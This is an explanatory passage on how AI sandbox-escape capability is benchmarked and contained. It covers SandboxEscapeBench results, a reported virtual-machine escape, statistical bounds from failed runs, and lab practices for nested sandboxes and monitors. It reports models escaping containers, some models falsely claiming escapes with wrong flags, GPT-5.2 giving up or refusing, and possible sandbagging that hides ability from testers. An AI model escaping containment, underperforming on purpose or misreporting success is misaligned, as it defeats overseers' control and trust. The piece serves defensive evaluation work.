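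Marchand and colleagues also tried telling models which weakness was present. With small budgets, the hint sped up both leading models considerably, which means they had been spending much of their early effort on finding the weakness. With larger budgets, it roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 learned useful things while searching, and that the hint may have narrowed its search too early.

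### Two months later

Soon after releasing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models with 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original limit. Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, including the five that every earlier model had failed. The public tasks are therefore too easy to show whether a later model is better at escaping. AISI has kept a private set for its own tests.

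The updated paper compares Mythos Preview's 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, which exaggerates the gap. The 100% is the share of tasks Mythos Preview solved at least once in five runs, while the 56% is the share of Opus 4.5's runs that succeeded. Mythos Preview failed in 14 of its 90 runs, so it succeeded in 84% of them. Some of the remaining gap may come from the larger budget.

In all 14 failures, the model had crashed its own sandbox and could no longer run useful commands. Crashes also accounted for 47% to 65% of failures by three other new models. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's access. That makes sense for measuring escapes, but a sandbox that lets a model crash the machine has still failed to protect it. Success on the harder tasks levelled off at large budgets mostly because of these crashes, so this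 doesn't show that the models had reached the limit of their ability.

### Scripts for the planned routes, models for the others

For each task, the designers wrote a reference script that exploits the planted weakness and retrieves the flag. If the script works, the planned route is open and the scoring is correct. Models also found four routes that such scripts would have missed. In one case, Opus 4.5 had a ready-made program for exploiting the planted kernel flaw but chose a different flaw in the same kernel.

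The designers closed these routes, for example by disabling password logins and removing a kernel feature that one task didn't need. The reference scripts didn't use those routes, so they would have worked before and after the repairs. AISI concludes that container setups can have gaps even when security-conscious people design them.

Instead of prepared exploit scripts, testers can use a model-driven attacker, which is an AI model told to break a sandbox. It was better than the scripts at finding what the designers had missed, but it may not have found everything. Marchand and colleagues looked for further shortcuts by reading transcripts of successful escapes, so they could not have found a route that no model took.

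### What the benchmark leaves out

Every planted weakness belongs to a known class and has a published exploit. Marchand and colleagues excluded zero-days so that they could compare models on a fixed set of problems. A model may have learned about these weaknesses in training, so its score is weaker evidence of whether it could find a new one. The benchmark also excludes attacks on the processor, the virtual machine and the people running the test.

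Nothing monitors the model during a run, so the benchmark does not measure discretion. A model that escapes after a hundred noisy attempts scores the same as one that escapes with its first careful step. The benchmark does not measure waiting either, since the weakness is there from the start. It also does not measure propensity, because the prompt orders the model to escape.

Testers could measure a model's discretion by adding a monitor that ends the run when it detects an attack. They could then estimate the two chances used in the defender's calculation described earlier: that a probe succeeds, and that it triggers an effective response. A model that escapes in 80% of unmonitored runs might escape in only 10% of monitored ones. The second figure would be more useful to a company that monitors its agents.

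### A virtual machine with nothing planted in it

The Trail of Bits test described earlier, published on August 26, 2026, used the kind of virtual machine that the engineer normally relied on as a sandbox. Nobody had planted a weakness in it, so the test could show whether an ordinary setup had weaknesses that GPT-5.6-Cyber could exploit.

The model found another route after each of the engineer's two updates. A script that repeated the previous attack would have failed both times, and a maintainer might have concluded that the machine was safe.

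The test also produced a list of flaws to fix. The model recorded four besides those it used in the final escape, and two of these four were in the virtual machine software itself. The engineer did little except restart the computer when the model crashed it.

Unlike in real use, the engineer started the agent on the host and gave it a login to the virtual machine, because escape attempts were likely to crash that machine. This meant the agent could in principle have cheated by reading the flag directly, so the engineer relied on being able to check the final exploit afterwards. The host's protections against processor flaws were also off. The model noticed and tried to exploit this, but the attack was too unreliable, and the successful escape did not depend on it.

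A single escape shows that a machine has a vulnerability, but estimating how often the model would succeed requires repeated runs of the same configuration, which Trail of Bits did not report. This matters most for Firecracker, the stripped-down virtual machine software from which the model did not escape. Firecracker is probably much harder to break, as the firm concludes, but this one result can't show how much harder.

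### When nothing gets out

A sound boundary is only one of several reasons why a model might fail to escape.

| Possible reason | What would suggest it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Weak prompting or tools | The model misunderstands the goal or lacks a program it needs | Improve the harness or give a hint |
| Refusal or giving up | The run ends with most of the budget unspent | Try another prompt or model |
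| Sandbagging | The model fails at steps it has managed elsewhere | Give it a working script and see if it still fails |
| Too little compute | The model is still making progress when the budget runs out | Raise the budget |
| A faulty test | Even the reference script fails | Repair the test and repeat it |
| A sound boundary | Varied, competent attempts all fail, and the logs show what blocked them | Repeat with stronger models |

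Refusal and giving up had a large effect in SandboxEscapeBench. GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of its runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. One hypothesis from Marchand and colleagues is that a training update weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also refused four of the 18 tasks at the start and used refusal language at some point in about 46% of its runs. It stopped early in 92% of the runs it failed, often saying that the task was impossible or beyond its abilities. Opus 4.5 never stopped early. GPT-5.2's lower escape rate may therefore reflect less skill at escaping or just less willingness to keep trying.

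A tester who saw only GPT-5.2's results might mistake its refusals for strength in the container. Those refusals would be welcome in a deployed product, but someone else could attack the same container with a different prompt or a model that doesn't refuse.

Some models also claim to have escaped when they haven't. DeepSeek-R1 did this in 87% of its failed runs and submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run. The benchmark rejected these claims because it checks the exact text of the flag, but a tester who relied on the model's own account would have recorded holes that weren't there.

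*SandboxBench*, a separate benchmark from Inspect Evals, shows how a faulty test can look like a secure sandbox. Gemini 2.5 Pro escaped from five of the seven weakened containers, but not from a container with default settings and no planted flaw. It failed in one of the other two weakened containers because files that the attack needed were missing. It also failed to find planted credentials in a cloud service because the service didn't exist in the test setup. The documentation defines "Contained" to cover both a sandbox that blocked the technique and an agent that never managed to attempt it properly.

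Weakened containers are still worth including as controls. If a model escapes from a copy of the sandbox that has a planted hole, its prompt, tools and budget are good enough for holes of that difficulty. If the same model then fails to escape from the unmodified copy, it is more likely that the boundary is sound, though that copy could still have a harder hole.

Controls are less useful against sandbagging. A model that wanted to hide its ability could exploit the planted hole, which the testers know about, and ignore one they don't know about. The model's written reasoning may not reveal this, for the same reason that it may not reveal a suspicion of being tested. Testers can compare several models from different developers, which are less likely to hold back in the same way. One model's failure to escape is weak evidence if another model with no more skill gets out.

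A failed attack is most informative when the attempt was competent and testers can identify what stopped it. In recent years, researchers had reported several Firefox escapes that worked by tampering with shared objects in the browser's privileged process. Mozilla responded by locking those objects by default instead of fixing the bugs one at a time. When it later read the logs of its AI attackers, it found many attempts at this kind of escape, all blocked by the change. Mozilla could not have learned this from a count of zero escapes alone.

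### What 300 failures can rule out

Let *p* be the probability that a model escapes in a single run. If *n* runs are independent, the probability that none of them escapes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the model doesn't escape in 300 runs, the upper bound on the escape rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. At any higher rate, the model would have had more than a 95% chance of escaping at least once.

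The original models had only five runs at each task. Zero escapes in five runs gives an upper bound of 45% on the escape rate, so a model that failed every time could still be able to escape in nearly half of all attempts. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs. A large company could afford that at $1 per run, or about $3,000 in total, but runs of 100 million tokens would probably cost far more.

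Even a bound of 1% leaves room for many escapes. At exactly that rate, a thousand determined attempts would produce ten on average.

The result holds only for the model, prompt, configuration and token budget that the testers used. If an escape takes at least 20 million tokens, no number of runs at 2.5 million will produce one. Updating a package or sharing one more folder changes the configuration, so the old result may no longer apply.

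The runs may not be independent either. If a model starts every run with the same three ideas and never tries others, 300 runs are little better than one. There can also be fewer real attempts than runs. If the model refused in 150 of the 300, the upper bound on its success rate when it does try is about 2%. Excluding runs is reasonable when the model refused at the start, but riskier when it gave up later, because a model may give up when the sandbox is hard to escape.

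### What each kind of test can establish

Static exploits and model-driven attackers both test whether the sandbox can contain an attack. Tempting a model to cross a boundary, as in Siren, tests whether it will do so without being told to.

| | Static exploits | Model-driven attacker | Tempted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the testers do | Run prepared attack code | Tell a model to break out | Give a model ordinary work and leave an opening nearby |
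| What an escape establishes | A known hole is open | A hole is open, whether or not anyone had listed it | The model sometimes crosses the boundary unasked |
| What no escape establishes | That attack fails on that configuration | An upper bound on the success rate for that model, prompt, budget and configuration | An upper bound on how often that model crosses in similar situations |
| What remains unknown | Whether there are other holes | Whether a stronger model would get out, and whether any model would try unasked | Whether the sandbox would hold against a determined attempt |
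| Repeatability | High | Results vary between runs | Results vary between runs |

None of the three tests, in its usual form, can show whether a model would wait for weeks. As the earlier calculation showed, the bound for a tempted model applies to real use only if suspecting a test doesn't change the model's behavior.

The results can also conflict without any of them being wrong. A sandbox might resist every static exploit but fail against a model-driven attacker, while a tempted model never crosses its boundary during testing. That would mean the sandbox has a hole its makers didn't know about, and the tested model can use it but usually doesn't. A company could reasonably keep using that model while repairing the hole, but it would be unwise to put a different model in the same sandbox, since the new one might be more likely to use the hole.

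Static exploits remain useful alongside model-driven attackers because they are cheap to run and precise. Mozilla's AI harness creates a reproducible test case for each bug, which engineers can rerun after every code change. A route that a model took hours to discover can then be checked in seconds. Because these tests detect old holes that reopen, the more expensive model can be used to look for new ones.

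OpenAI plans to use agents to try to break the security invariants of its own systems, and it recommends that other organisations do the same. An invariant is a property that must hold at all times, such as "no evaluation sandbox can reach the internet". OpenAI has begun with its existing security testing and is moving towards agents that test continuously. It is also adding simpler automated probes and tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm when something touches them.

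An invariant gives the attacking agent a definite goal and its owner a clear result, but it covers only what somebody thought to write down. An agent testing "no direct connection to the internet" might report that the invariant holds while a shared package service provides an indirect connection, as happened at OpenAI in July. The invariant has to describe the outcome the owner wants to prevent, rather than one way of preventing it.

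Google applies a similar idea to new code. Its AI tools examine changes to Chrome every 24 hours, and in May 2026 they stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. This is easier than testing a whole sandbox because each change is small. Because a change can make old code unsafe, Google also has models look for harmful interactions between new code and the rest of the browser.

### Containing the test

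A tester can read a static exploit before running it and see what it will do if it works. An attacking model chooses its attacks as it goes, so the tester can't review them in advance, and the sandbox being tested for escapes needs to run inside a second sandbox.

SandboxEscapeBench runs the container inside a virtual machine with no known vulnerabilities for this purpose. That was sensible for the original models, but after the Trail of Bits result, an ordinary virtual machine is no longer a dependable outer layer for the strongest models. The containers could also connect to the internet, and in one of the unplanned escapes the model used this connection to download a publicly known login key. A model that got out of the virtual machine, or decided to look for answers elsewhere, could have reached real systems.

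In August 2026 Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow stricter practices. By default, a cyber test should run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's interface, and the keys for that interface should stay outside the sandbox. Testers should verify this setup before every evaluation. Anthropic admitted that its own earlier tests had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

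The model should then attack the sandbox before the real test begins. It studies the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic wants close human supervision during this stage, no internet access and ideally a second sandbox around the first. It also recommends testing at length because some evaluations involve thousands of runs, and a brief trial could easily miss a hole that the model would find only once in a thousand runs.

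Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution, since models that face impossible tasks tend to look for other ways to finish. But an escape test has no solution if the sandbox has no holes, so the model needs an acceptable way to end the run, such as reporting what it tried and why it failed. Otherwise, a model that can't get through the inner boundary could try to get through the outer one.

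Anthropic recommends stating the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as facts, such as "You do not have internet access". If somebody has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies but the factual statement is false, as it was in the incidents Anthropic investigated. An escape test has to state its limits especially clearly, because the prompt tells the model to break one boundary and respect another.

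A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, commands and network traffic, and end the run if the model goes out of scope. In an escape test, the monitor has to let the model attack the inner sandbox and stop it at the outer one. If the monitor also stops attacks on the inner sandbox, testers may wrongly conclude that the inner sandbox contained the model. For its evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

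Google avoids part of the problem by having its models read Chrome's source code without running it. The models can't change the machine they work on or open files outside the source code folders, and a separate system blocks any network request that isn't approved. Reading the code is much safer than a live attack, but it can't confirm that a suspected escape would work. Mozilla accepts more risk to get that confirmation and runs its AI attackers in temporary virtual machines, each assigned to a particular file.

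An outer sandbox needs testing too. Another model could attack it inside a third sandbox, but there will always be a last layer that no model has attacked safely. That layer can at least be simple. The sandbox under test may need shared folders, a display and package downloads, while the one around it only has to run a machine and carry messages to and from the model, so it exposes much less code.

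Static tests suit this last layer because its rules are few and easy to state. Before each run, a script can try to open an outside connection and cancel the run if the connection succeeds. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEval, a benchmark that checks a test harness in a similar way, by running untrusted code and looking for leaked data, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access.

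Testers also have to be able to stop all runs at once. OpenAI is building tools that can halt evaluations across the company by workload, type of agent or task, so that responders don't have to find and stop each run separately. Trail of Bits recommends limiting how long an agent can work and giving it a clean environment each time, so that what it discovers in one run doesn't carry over to the next.
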